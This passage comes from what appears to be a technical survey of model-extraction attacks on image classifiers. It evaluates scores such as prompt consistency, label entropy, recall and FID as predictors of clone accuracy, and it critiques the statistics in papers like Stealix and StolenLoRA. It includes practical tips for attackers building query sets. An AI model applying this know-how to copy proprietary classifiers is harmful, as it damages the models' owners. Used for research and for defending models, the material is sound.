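Picking the best of many noisy scores also biases the result upward. If ten prompts all had a true consistency of 0.7 and were scored on ten images each, the highest score would average 0.90. A budget of 500 queries per class covers fifty such prompts, and their highest score would average 0.98. This affects the published comparisons, because Zhuang and colleagues report the best consistency their own method achieved but measure two rival methods, whose prompts stay fixed, on 500 images per class. If the best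 values are ten-image estimates, part of the lead is due to luck. At least one figure, 71.0%, seems to rest on more images, since ten images can only give multiples of 10% and even an average over three runs could not equal 71.0%.

With 100 images per prompt, the standard error would drop to about 0.05, but 500 queries would then cover only five prompts. An evaluator can avoid the bias with fewer queries by generating new images from the highest-scoring prompt and scoring it again.

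### The correlation with feature distance

To check whether consistent prompts produce images closer to the victim's data, Zhuang and colleagues collected 150 consistency values per class, each from a different prompt. For each prompt, they averaged the feature vectors of its synthetic images and measured the distance from that average to the average for the victim's data. They took the features from the victim, just before its final layer. Then they computed Spearman's rank correlation between consistency and distance, which is −1 when the most consistent prompts always have the smallest distances and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The last column of the table, calculated from the first two columns of figures, gives the number of independent points at which a correlation of that size would have the printed p-value.

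| Dataset | Rank correlation | Printed p-value | Points implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | −0.63 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 34 |
| PASCAL VOC | −0.64 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.73 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 39 |
| DomainNet | −0.88 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁶ | about 79 |

All four correlations have the expected sign, and the one for DomainNet, where the victim was trained on photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, is very strong. However, the p-values don't fit the stated sample. With 150 independent points, a correlation of −0.63 has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷, and pooling ten classes into 1,500 points would make it far smaller. Zhuang and colleagues don't explain how they combined ten or more classes into one number per dataset, and Zhuang's dissertation prints the same table without explaining it either.

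They may have averaged both columns over the classes. An average p-value depends almost entirely on the largest values, so one EuroSAT class could then have a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁴. At 150 points, that corresponds to a correlation of only −0.27, and the score would be a poor guide for that class despite the good average.

If they instead pooled the points of all classes, the correlation could reflect differences between classes. Suppose the generator draws forests well and motorways badly, so that every forest prompt has high consistency and a short distance, and every motorway prompt has low consistency and a long distance. The pooled correlation would be strongly negative even if consistency were unrelated to distance among the motorway prompts alone. A copier only chooses between prompts for the same class, so the correlation within each class is the relevant one. Reporting ten correlations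 per dataset, one for each class, would show whether consistency helps with that choice.

The prompts also depend on each other, because the search builds new prompts partly from images that earlier prompts produced. Even a correctly pooled p-value would therefore overstate the evidence.

### What the distance leaves out

The distance in this test compares two averages and ignores spread, like the first term of FID without the second. A prompt that produced only the most typical forest picture would have a very short distance, and so would one whose pictures covered every kind of forest. So the test can support a link between consistency and average resemblance, but it doesn't measure variety.

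The test may even favour narrow prompts slightly. If the average comes from the same ten images as the consistency score, chance variation adds about a tenth of the images' total variance to the expected squared distance. This addition grows as the images become more varied, starting from zero for ten copies of one picture, so if two prompts were centred on the same point, the narrower one would tend to look closer.

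Using the victim's own features also builds some of the correlation into the measurement. The victim's final layer is a linear function of those features, so images labelled "forest" must lie on the forest side of the boundaries, where most of the victim's own forest pictures are. When more of a prompt's images cross to that side, their average almost has to move towards the forest average, even if the images look nothing like forests. Repeating the test with the features of a public network such as DINOv2 would show how much of the correlation remains.

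### A test with equal numbers of accepted images

Zhuang and colleagues also tested more directly whether consistency matters for the clone. They generated 500 images from a prompt at the 25th percentile of consistency and 500 from the most consistent prompt. They kept only the *accepted* images, those that the victim assigned to the intended class, and then discarded accepted images from the more consistent prompt until both sets were the same size. They couldn't use the least consistent prompt because none of its images were accepted. If they hadn't matched the sizes, a prompt with a consistency of 0.9 would have supplied 450 images and one with 0.3 only 150, and the larger set would probably have produced a better clone because of its size.

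When the number of images and their labels were the same, the more consistent prompts still gave the more accurate clone on all four datasets. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the outcome is the clone's accuracy, which is measured without the victim's features. Accepted images from a consistent prompt are evidently more useful for training the clone than those from an inconsistent one. One plausible reason is that a prompt with a high rejection rate produces images near the edge of the class or outside it, so the few that the victim accepts pass narrowly or by accident.

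The comparison used prompts with widely separated consistency scores, so it can't show whether raising consistency from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth using any queries for. It also left out the rejected images. In the actual attack, Zhuang and colleagues train the clone on those as well, since an image that misses its intended class still gets a usable label from the victim. A prompt with low consistency is therefore less wasteful in practice than in this test.

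### Consistent but narrow prompts

A prompt that yields the same image every time scores 1 if the victim assigns that image to the intended class. Generators rarely produce exact duplicates, but they often produce images of the same object in the same pose against a similar background.

Ranking prompts by consistency can make this worse. Suppose one prompt for stop signs always produces an unobstructed sign in daylight, and another produces signs at night, in snow and half hidden by branches. The victim labels every image from the first prompt as a stop sign, but only eight in ten from the second. The first prompt therefore scores higher, although the clone would learn much less from its images about how stop signs vary. The victim is less likely to give the intended label to images that are further from the typical case, so a search guided by consistency alone tends to favour prompts that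 produce similar images.

Zhuang and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using many prompts per class, derived from different images. The variety of their query sets comes from these prompts, not from the score. In their CIFAR-10 results, a rival method that used a single class-name prompt per class had similar consistency, but its clone was 22 points less accurate. An attacker can guard against narrow prompts by also computing a reference-free measure such as the Vendi Score.

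### Label entropy

Prompt consistency measures one prompt for one class. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, proposed judging the whole query set by the spread of the victim's labels. They call this spread the set's diversity and describe it as the key to a good clone.

Let $p_c(q_i)$ be the probability that the victim gives to class $c$ for query $q_i$. With $n$ queries and $K$ classes, label entropy first averages the answers and then takes the entropy of the average:

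$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_c(q_i) \qquad H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar{p}_c \ln \bar{p}_c$$

If the victim returns hard labels, $\bar{p}_c$ is the share of queries with label $c$. The entropy is at most $\ln K$, which is 2.303 for ten classes. It is the first of the two terms in the Inception Score, with the victim as the classifier. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of classes, which is easier to picture.

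Unlike coverage and FID, the score hardly depends on the size of the query set. With hard labels and balanced classes, chance lowers the expected value by about $(K-1)/2n$. For ten classes, the reduction is 0.045 with 100 queries and less than 0.001 with 5,000.

### Six query sets on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues sent six kinds of query to a CIFAR-10 victim model with 93.0% accuracy and trained a clone on each kind. The third column gives their entropies as effective numbers of classes.

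| Query images | Label entropy | Effective classes | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 1.05 | 2.9 | 18.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.10 | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' generator | 1.95 | 7.0 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 8.7 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 92.5% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of noise and house numbers. Their rank correlation is 0.94, which is good for a score that needs no real images. Two unrelated rankings of six points would agree at least this well in fewer than one case in 100.

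The faces are real photographs, but they produced the worst clone, worse even than the one trained on noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism does not make a query set useful. Their generator's results support this conclusion, since its images look little like CIFAR-10 but worked almost as well as CIFAR-100.

The correlation rests on six points and does not show that entropy is the cause. The sets fall into two groups, with no entropy values between 1.20 and 1.95, and the correlation reflects almost entirely the gap between these groups. Within the upper group, clone accuracy rose by 0.3 points as entropy rose from 1.95 to 2.16. Within the lower group, faces and house numbers had nearly the same entropy, but their clones differed by 18.5 points. Truong and colleagues obtained up to 66.6% with house numbers on a similar victim, so the same source of images can give very different clones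 depending on how the copier uses it. The sets also differ in size. The figures for noise and for the generator match those for a budget of 20 million queries, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

A simpler explanation fits the table nearly as well. The useful sets may be those closest to the victim's own data in the victim's feature space. Liu and colleagues plotted the victim's features for 512 images from each of several generators and for the victim's own data. They report that, in general, the attack worked better when the two sets of features matched more closely. Noise lay outside the victim's data, and their own images lay closer to it. Resemblance in the victim's features and label entropy therefore rose together, so their effects can't be separated using these six sets.

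Liu and colleagues also report an exception, the method of Truong and colleagues, which trains a generator to produce images on which victim and clone disagree. Its query sets had comparatively low label entropy, but in Liu and colleagues' rerun its clone reached 86.9%, close to the 88.5% of the method they designed around entropy. They accept that difficult queries can also produce a good clone, and they conclude that diversity is one of the key factors. Their evidence supports this weaker claim better than it supports the paper's earlier heading, "Diversity is All You Need".

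The noise result also shows that prompt consistency can be misleading. An entropy of 1.20 is possible only if at least one class receives an average probability of about 0.32 or more. For CelebA the minimum is about 0.40. Victims therefore assign unfamiliar images mostly to a few classes, rather than giving each of the ten classes a 10% chance. A prompt that produced pure noise could look moderately consistent if its intended class was one of these few. Comparing a prompt's score with the share of unrelated images that receive the same label would correct for this.

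### Two query sets with a perfect score

A query set can reach the ten-class maximum of 2.303 and still be nearly worthless. Consider two such sets:

1. The first is the set that also earned a perfect Inception Score: one image per class, each confidently labelled and repeated 500 times. A clone that memorises ten pictures fits the victim's answers perfectly.
2. In the second set, all the images are different, but the victim gives each one a probability of 0.1 for every class. The average is also 0.1 for every class, so the entropy is again 2.303. A clone that ignores its input and always outputs ten equal probabilities fits perfectly, and it will be right on about 10% of the test images.

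One can detect the second set by taking the entropy of each prediction first and then averaging the entropies. This average, the second term of the Inception Score, is high when the victim's predictions for individual images are uncertain. It can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because mixing predictions can only add uncertainty. The difference between the two is the logarithm of the Inception Score, and it measures how much the victim's prediction changes from one image to another. The table compares the two hard cases with a good query set and a mixed one.

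| Query set | Average first, then entropy | Entropy first, then average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain image per class, repeated | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| All predictions flat | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 |
| Varied images, all certain, balanced classes | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Half of the images flat, half certain and balanced | 2.303 | 1.151 | 1.151 |

Reporting both quantities distinguishes the flat set from the rest. The ten repeated pictures produce the same victim label frequencies as a varied query set, so neither the quantities in the table nor any other function of those frequencies can tell the two apart. Detecting repetition requires comparing the images themselves.

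The order of the steps also matters for reading Liu and colleagues' table, where CIFAR-10's own images score 2.30. A 93% accurate victim classifies most of its own training data with high confidence, so its single predictions have low entropy, and Liu and colleagues must have averaged the predictions before computing entropy. The 1.20 for noise could therefore mean either that the victim classifies each noise image with high confidence but puts different ones in different classes, or that it gives nearly every noise image the same low-confidence prediction. The second seems more likely, because when Liu and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most to the victim's predictions, the maps for noise images followed almost the same pattern every time.

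With hard labels, the flat set has no fixed score, because the top class depends on tiny differences between nearly equal probabilities. The entropy is 0 if these differences always favour the same class, and 2.303 if they favour all classes equally often.

### A missing class

Label entropy can be close to its maximum even when the victim never assigns one of the labels. Suppose a query set has equal numbers of images for ten intended classes, and prompt consistency is 1 for nine of them. The victim labels all the images of the tenth class, "lorry", as "car". The "car" label then has a share of 0.2, eight labels have 0.1 each, and "lorry" has none. The entropy is 2.16, only 6% below the maximum and the same as for CIFAR-100 in the table above. But the clone gets no training images labelled "lorry", so its accuracy on a balanced test set can't exceed about 90%.

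The attacker already has the label counts, which show the failure immediately. Label entropy reduces these ten counts to one number, which is convenient for ranking many query sets but poor for examining a single one. With few classes, even that one number can reveal a failure. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a filter that sorts images into safe and unsafe for work. A rival method failed to generate unsafe images, and its clone did no better than guessing. If the victim labelled all the images "safe", the label entropy would be 0, and the attacker would know something was wrong before training a clone.

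The two scores also measure different failures. If the victim assigned labels evenly and at random, label entropy would be at its maximum, but average prompt consistency would be only 0.1. A consistency of 1 for every prompt does guarantee maximum hard-label entropy, provided that each prompt supplies the same number of images.

### The same quantity as a training loss

Label entropy appeared in extraction methods before Liu and colleagues used it as a score. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, trained their generator partly on a *class-diversity loss*, which they took from an earlier method called DeGAN. For a batch of $N$ generated images, it is the negative of label entropy:

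$$L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \alpha_c \ln \alpha_c \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_c(x_i)$$

Here $C_c(x_i)$ is the probability that the *clone* gives to class $c$. The loss uses the clone because training requires gradients with respect to the images, which the attacker can compute for the clone but not for a victim that only answers queries. The loss falls as the clone's average prediction becomes more even across classes. Sanyal and colleagues wanted this balance because they argue that a clone learns rare classes badly when the victim returns only hard labels, as theirs did.

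They ran the method with and without the loss on a CIFAR-10 victim. Before training with the loss, the generator produced very few images in three of the ten classes. Afterwards the classes were roughly even, and clone accuracy was about 6% higher. This is stronger causal evidence than the six query sets, because only the loss changed, while the generator, victim and budget stayed the same. The gain is also much smaller than the gap of more than 50 points between the high-entropy and low-entropy groups in Liu and colleagues' table, so most of that gap probably comes from other differences between the images.

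Liu and colleagues removed nearly every other part of the method and trained their generator on the diversity loss alone. On CIFAR-10 their clone reached 88.5% accuracy, against 89.6% for the soft-label version of Sanyal and colleagues' method, which first trains the generator on a set of unrelated or artificial images. When Liu and colleagues dropped that initial stage from the fuller method, its accuracy fell to 84.9%. So a generator can do well when trained only for label entropy, but the initial stage adds several percentage points of accuracy to a method that already has the diversity loss.

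They also tried both orders of calculation as losses. The *sample-level* version takes the entropy of each prediction before averaging, which rewards the generator for images the clone is uncertain about. Taken to its limit, it would lead to the set of flat predictions described above. In practice it worked well on all three datasets they tried, though not quite as well as averaging first. It probably worked because the loss measures the clone's uncertainty, not the victim's. The victim may clearly classify an image that a half-trained clone can't, and the clone can then learn from the victim's label. Once it has, its prediction for that image is no longer flat. This correction doesn't happen when the victim's own prediction is flat.

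A third version counted the clone's top classes and ignored its probabilities. It also worked, but the result is hard to interpret. A count doesn't change when an image changes slightly, so the formula as printed gives the generator no gradient to learn from. If Liu and colleagues used no workaround, the generator had barely learned anything, and the good result would be evidence that the loss isn't important.

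A generator trained on label entropy tends to score well on it, just as a generator tuned on Inception features gets a low FID. The training objective and the score differ here, though, because training uses the clone's predictions and the score uses the victim's. The generator of Liu and colleagues reached a label entropy of 1.95, or about seven effective classes out of ten, so an even spread in the clone's predictions seems to carry over only partly to the victim's. An evaluator should therefore compute the score from the victim's labels and treat a high value as weaker evidence if the generator was trained with this loss.

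### Victims with uneven classes

Maximum entropy is the right target only if the victim distribution is balanced. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in every class, but 95% of a medical classifier's inputs might be healthy scans. Images drawn from that distribution would have a label entropy of about 0.20, while the maximum for two classes is 0.69. A set of queries that matched the victim distribution perfectly would therefore score much lower than an even mix of the two classes.

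The mixture may still produce the better clone for some purposes because it contains more examples of the rare class, but it uses half the budget on images that make up 5% of what the victim classifies. Which set is better depends on whether the evaluator cares about average agreement or about every class equally. Using label entropy to compare the sets implicitly favours treating every class equally.

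Liu and colleagues tested their method on an uneven version of CIFAR-10, with between 3,200 and 5,000 training images per class. Their clone reached 78.3%, slightly above the 77.6% and 76.6% of two rivals, and they conclude that the attack doesn't require a balanced victim. But the imbalance was very mild. If the counts rise in equal steps, the victim's own data has a label entropy of 2.29, within 0.01 of the maximum, so a generator optimized for perfectly balanced labels would still nearly match the victim's class frequencies. A victim like the medical classifier would be a real test. An evaluator who knows the victim's class frequencies could also compare the label shares with those instead of with an even split.

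## How well image scores predict the clone's accuracy in experiments

If an image score measures the quality of an attack, query sets with better scores should produce better clones. Testing this requires several query sets, each with a score and a clone accuracy, ideally from experiments in which only the images change. The comparison of six query sets by label entropy was a small test of this kind. Two papers from 2025 contain enough data for similar tests of recall and FID, though neither was designed to test a score.

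### Recall in three text-to-image attacks

Zhuang and colleagues report recall for three methods that all generate queries with Stable Diffusion. Real Guidance uses the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. DA-Fusion learns a numerical prompt from the attacker's one real image of each class. Stealix, their own method, searches for many prompts per class. All three used 500 queries per class, hard labels and the same clone network, and each accuracy is the mean of three runs. Each table cell gives recall, then clone accuracy.

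| Victim's data | Real Guidance | DA-Fusion | Stealix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.29, 51.2% | 0.43, 59.0% | 0.49, 65.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.07, 24.0% | 0.06, 16.4% | 0.30, 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.40, 27.4% | 0.48, 26.7% | 0.76, 49.6% |
| DomainNet | 0.41, 31.9% | 0.24, 28.4% | 0.66, 48.4% |

On three of the four datasets, the methods rank in the same order by recall as by clone accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DA-Fusion has higher recall than Real Guidance, but its clone is 0.7 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. If recall and accuracy were unrelated, the two orders would match on at least three of the four datasets only 1.6% of the time.

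That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Stealix comes top on both measures in all four cases. Something other than recall could explain its lead and would then produce the same result each time. Without Stealix, recall ranks the other two methods correctly in three cases out of four, and guessing by coin toss would do at least as well with a probability of 5 in 16.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger differences in recall predict larger differences in accuracy. Stealix leads Real Guidance in recall by 0.20 on EuroSAT, 0.23 on PASCAL VOC, 0.25 on DomainNet and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, and its leads in accuracy rise almost in proportion, from 14.7 to 16.0, 16.5 and 22.2 points. This does not hold against DA-Fusion. Stealix's largest lead over it in recall is 0.42, on DomainNet, but its lead in accuracy there is smaller than on PASCAL VOC and CIFAR-10, where it leads in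 recall by 0.24 and 0.28. On PASCAL VOC, Real Guidance and DA-Fusion differ by only 0.01 in recall but by 7.6 points in accuracy.

Recall values from different datasets can't be compared. The clone reached 65.9% accuracy on EuroSAT with a recall of 0.49, but 26.7% on CIFAR-10 with a recall of 0.48, even though the EuroSAT victim was only 4.4 points more accurate than the CIFAR-10 one.

On EuroSAT, Stealix's images were more consistent with their prompts and more diverse than Real Guidance's, so either difference could explain its better clone. On the other three datasets, Zhuang and colleagues report similar prompt consistency for the two methods and attribute Stealix's better clones to diversity. This is reasonable, but similar consistency doesn't establish similar precision. The victim may label an image "frog" even if the image lies outside every ball around a real frog. The paper doesn't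 report nearest-neighbour precision, so Stealix's images may also have resembled the victim's more closely.

Another of their experiments comes closer to changing only the images. They ran Stealix without its search, fitting the prompts to the real image alone and ignoring the victim model's outputs. Clone accuracy fell by 5.8 points on EuroSAT, 13.3 on PASCAL VOC, 15.8 on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on DomainNet. Because the generator and budget were the same, recall for both versions would have made a better test than the comparison with rival methods, but the published recall figures cover only the full version.

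### The same images with different clone networks

For EuroSAT, Zhuang and colleagues also trained clones with four network designs. None of the three methods uses the clone to make its images, so the choice of clone network doesn't affect recall.

| Clone network | Real Guidance (recall 0.29) | DA-Fusion (recall 0.43) | Stealix (recall 0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.2% | 59.0% | 65.9% |
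| ResNet-34 | 52.0% | 53.3% | 67.9% |
| VGG-16 | 43.9% | 58.8% | 66.0% |
| MobileNet | 40.6% | 48.6% | 51.9% |

Recall gives the correct order in every row, but the gap in clone accuracy between Real Guidance and DA-Fusion ranges from 1.3 points with ResNet-34 to 14.9 with VGG-16. An evaluator who knew that DA-Fusion's recall was 0.14 higher could have predicted which clone would be more accurate, but not whether the difference would matter.

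The clone's network can also affect its accuracy more than the images do. With Stealix's queries, a ResNet-34 clone was 16 points more accurate than a MobileNet clone, while the best and worst image sets for a ResNet-18 clone differed by 14.7 points. MobileNet is a smaller network, and even with the victim's own training images it reached only 89.2%, against about 95.6% for the other three networks. Image scores should therefore be compared with clone accuracy only when the clone's design is fixed.

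### FID in five attacks

In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers built by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a pre-trained network, called the *backbone*, and trains only small matrices added to it. The clone had the same backbone as the victim in one setting, and a backbone with the same general design but different pre-training in the other. The victim returned soft labels, and the budget was 10,000 queries.

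They compared five sources of queries:

- KnockoffNets, ActiveThief and E³ draw on a public collection of three million captioned photographs. ActiveThief looks for the most informative ones, and E³ for those whose captions resemble the class names.
- DFME is the method of Truong and colleagues, which trains a generator from scratch.
- StolenLoRA uses a text-to-image model, with varied prompts written by a language model.

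The table uses the simpler of StolenLoRA's two variants, which sends the generated images without selecting among them. Each cell lists FID, then the clone's accuracy in per cent with the same backbone, then with a different one.

| Method | CUBS200 (birds) | Caltech256 (objects) | Indoor67 (rooms) | Food101 (dishes) | Flowers102 (flowers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets | 51.4 / 71.0 / 6.8 | 8.9 / 85.7 / 41.3 | 22.0 / 79.2 / 41.8 | 50.0 / 82.5 / 14.5 | 55.8 / 76.2 / 14.2 |
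| ActiveThief | 49.3 / 72.3 / 15.4 | 6.0 / 86.9 / 42.9 | 15.7 / 77.5 / 36.0 | 47.8 / 80.3 / 15.1 | 50.2 / 77.5 / 29.1 |
| DFME | 220.5 / 0.6 / 0.5 | 179.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 225.8 / 2.7 / 1.3 | 188.3 / 1.6 / 0.9 | 204.8 / 2.8 / 1.5 |
| E³ | 41.6 / 71.9 / 17.6 | 4.3 / 82.4 / 48.2 | 6.7 / 81.4 / 55.9 | 25.5 / 79.7 / 40.6 | 34.8 / 80.7 / 48.3 |
| StolenLoRA | 2.1 / 75.4 / 45.7 | 5.6 / 87.6 / 51.8 | 6.9 / 82.4 / 59.2 | 19.5 / 79.0 / 43.2 | 16.6 / 93.7 / 59.3 |

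Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well FID orders the clones. Rank the $n$ methods by FID and by accuracy, both from lowest to highest, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. If there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A correlation of −1 means that a lower FID always goes with a better clone. The correlations below use the unrounded figures and are given first with DFME and then without it, because its FID and accuracy are both far from those of the other methods.

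| Dataset | Same backbone, all five | Same backbone, no DFME | Different backbone, all five | Different backbone, no DFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Caltech256 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Indoor67 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Food101 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Flowers102 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −0.62 | −0.24 | −0.94 | −0.88 |

With different backbones, FID ranks the clones well whether or not DFME is included. With the same backbone, much of the apparent agreement between FID and clone accuracy comes from DFME, which failed completely and whose near-noise images are easy to tell from photographs of birds without FID.

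### Why Food101 gives two opposite answers

The correlation for Food101 with the same backbone is 0.0 because DFME, an easy case, offsets the other four methods, which are in exactly the wrong order. Of those four, StolenLoRA has the lowest FID and the lowest accuracy, followed on both measures by E³, ActiveThief and KnockoffNets. DFME has the highest FID and the worst clone. When all five methods are ranked from lowest to highest on each measure, DFME's ranks are 5 and 1, so it contributes 16 to the sum of squared rank differences. The other methods' ranks differ by one place, so each contributes 1. The sum is 20, and the correlation is $1 - 6 \times 20/120 = 0$.

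The ranking errors involve small differences in accuracy. The four clones range from 79.0% to 82.5%, and Wang and colleagues report one figure for each without a measure of spread, so some of the order could be due to chance. With a different backbone, the same four query sets produce clones with accuracies between 14.5% and 43.2%, and FID ranks all four correctly.

A likely explanation is that a clone with the victim's backbone has to learn only the small added matrices. The victim's answers to almost any photograph depend on these matrices as well as the backbone, so its answer to a picture of a street can help the clone learn how it classifies dishes. Extrapolation should work here because clone and victim process off-target images in nearly the same way. A clone with a different backbone lacks this advantage and needs food images to train on.

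The other datasets fit this account. Leaving out DFME, the accuracy gap between the best and worst clones on CUBS200 was 4.4 points when they shared the victim's backbone and 38.9 when they didn't. The gap grew from 4.9 to 23.1 points on Indoor67 and from 5.3 to 10.4 on Caltech256, where the change was smallest. FID seems to predict a clone's accuracy best when the choice of images matters most, so it is likely to be of little use when the clone shares the victim's backbone.

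### How much weight the FID correlations can bear

Five methods is a small sample. Two unrelated rankings of five items would be exactly opposite once in 120 cases, and two rankings of four once in 24. The five datasets don't provide five independent tests, because FID ranks the three photograph-based methods in the same order on all of them, with E³ best, then ActiveThief, then KnockoffNets. If E³ chooses good queries for some reason unrelated to FID, FID will look more predictive than it is on all five datasets.

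The comparison also provides little evidence about synthetic images, because only StolenLoRA uses realistic ones. Three of the other four methods use real photographs, and DFME's images are close to noise. A score could rank all five methods correctly and still fail to distinguish two text-to-image attacks.

The methods also choose queries differently, and FID can't separate the quality of a pool of images from how well an attacker picks from it. StolenLoRA's second variant queries the victim mainly about images on which the clone is unsure, and trains on some others using the prompt's class as the label. Wang and colleagues give a single FID for both variants, but the second was 13.3 points more accurate than the simpler one on Caltech256 with a different backbone, and 6.3 points less accurate on Flowers102 with the same backbone. Using the second variant instead of the simpler one changes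 only one of the ten correlations, that for Food101 with the same backbone, from 0.0 to −0.3.

Some of the FID values are also suspiciously low. StolenLoRA's synthetic birds scored 2.14 on CUBS200, which has about 6,000 training photographs. Chen's comparisons of real CIFAR-10 images with each other suggest that two sets of 6,000 real images would score about 8 from sampling error alone. Photographs of birds may vary less than CIFAR-10's ten classes, or the scores may come from a smaller layer of the feature network than usual. Since Wang and colleagues don't state how many images they scored, only the order within each column is safe to use.

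The size of an FID difference is a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On CUBS200, StolenLoRA's FID was 19 times lower than E³'s, and its clone was 3.4 points more accurate when the backbones matched and 28.2 points more accurate when they differed. On Caltech256, E³ had the lowest FID of all the methods, but when the backbones matched, only DFME's clone was less accurate. E³ uses the photographs whose captions are closest to the class names, so it may have found suitable pictures at the expense of variety, a trade-off that FID doesn't reveal.

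Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that would have been a much cleaner test. They kept the generator, victim and budget fixed and changed how the prompts were written. The table gives clone accuracy in per cent.

| Source of prompts | CUBS200, same backbone | Indoor67, same backbone | CUBS200, different backbone | Indoor67, different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 70.7 | 74.7 | 39.2 | 47.1 |
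| Language model, no set structure | 72.3 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 54.5 |
| Language model, set structure | 75.4 | 82.4 | 45.7 | 59.2 |
| Stronger language model, set structure | 76.3 | 83.1 | 49.2 | 63.6 |

The fixed structure requires the language model to specify a subject, background, angle, lighting and style. Accuracy rises down every column, and the clones with a different backbone gain more. The four image sets differ in their prompts and in nothing else that should matter, so changing the images alone can raise a clone's accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Comparing the sets' FID and recall with clone accuracy would be a better test of either score than the five-way comparison, but Wang and colleagues publish neither score for the individual sets.

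### Changing the number of images and keeping their source

Differences in image quality disappear when the attacker queries with random shares of the victim's own training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shafran and colleagues described earlier, half of the training set still produced a clone 13 points more accurate than a tenth of it. The gain was smaller on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The clone reached 77.85% with a tenth of the data and 81.94% with half, against the victim's 83.64%.

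Shafran and colleagues got 79.21% accuracy using a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set (5,000 images) as queries. Zhuang and colleagues also queried their victim with its training images, and their clone reached a similar 76.7% with 500 images per class, also 5,000 in total, though they used a different victim and hard labels. Their result is a useful ceiling for the first table in this section. Although Stealix's CIFAR-10 images had a recall of 0.76, the clone trained on them was 27 points less accurate than one trained on the same number of real images.

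On PASCAL VOC, the order was reversed. The victim's own training images gave a clone with 34.6% accuracy, and Stealix's synthetic images gave one with 40.0%. The synthetic set made the better clone because it was almost seven times as large, with 500 images per class compared with about 73 in the training set. No image score that compares distributions would rate the synthetic set higher.

Shafran and colleagues also tested attackers who held only part of the original training set. They filled the rest of a budget equal to that set's size with random pixels, house numbers or photographs from CIFAR-100. The added images barely helped an attacker who already held half of the training data. An attacker with less data gained more, but only CIFAR-100 and, in a separate case, 20 million images from the generator of Truong and colleagues brought the clone's accuracy close to the victim's.

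When an attacker with half of the training set adds an equal number of random images, precision falls from 1 to about 0.5, but the clone's accuracy hardly changes. Ranking the two query sets by precision would place the diluted one far lower, although it contains every useful image in the other. We would expect this result from the bound in terms of precision and recall. Evaluators should therefore read a precision score together with the number of images that fall inside the victim's region.

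### Scores that train a classifier

Researchers on image generation had already asked whether FID predicts how useful images are for training. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) proposed the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS), which is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated ones, each labelled with the class given to the generator. Training on real ImageNet photographs gave an accuracy of about 73%, compared with about 43% for images from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best generators by FID. Images from VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator with a worse FID, gave about 55%. Ravuri and Vinyals concluded that neither FID nor the Inception Score predicts CAS.

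That result was for generators from 2019. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with text-to-image models in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training*. They compared generator settings by *recognisability*, the share of images that a classifier trained on real photographs assigns to the intended class, and by diversity, the spread of features within a class. Stronger guidance tends to raise recognisability and reduce diversity, and the best training sets had a reasonable amount of both. Wang and colleagues cite the study for its finding that training on synthetic data can work much less well than training on real data, because current generators can't produce varied images of certain concepts at scale.

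Recognisability is measured in the same way as prompt consistency, but with an outside classifier instead of the victim. The trade-off between recognisability and diversity therefore supports the earlier worry that searching for consistent prompts will favour narrow ones. In the *Stealix* comparison, Zhuang and colleagues used a guidance scale of 9 for all three text-to-image methods, which is high for training data. Given the trade-off, Real Guidance might have had better recall at a lower scale, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its lower recall is due to the single prompt and how much to guidance.

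More recent work hasn't settled on one score. The 2026 study of synthetic skin lesions found that choosing a guidance setting by FID worked better than choosing one at random, but only slightly better when FID was computed with one of the study's two feature networks. All of these results come from ordinary training, where an image's label is the class named in the prompt, whereas in extraction the victim model labels the images.

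### What changes when the victim relabels the images

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate the two kinds of label. They generated 200,000 images for each dataset from class-name prompts and first trained the clone on the prompts' own labels, without querying the victim. On CIFAR-10, this clone reached 80.6% accuracy, which is in effect a CAS measurement. The clone therefore had most of its final accuracy before the extraction began.

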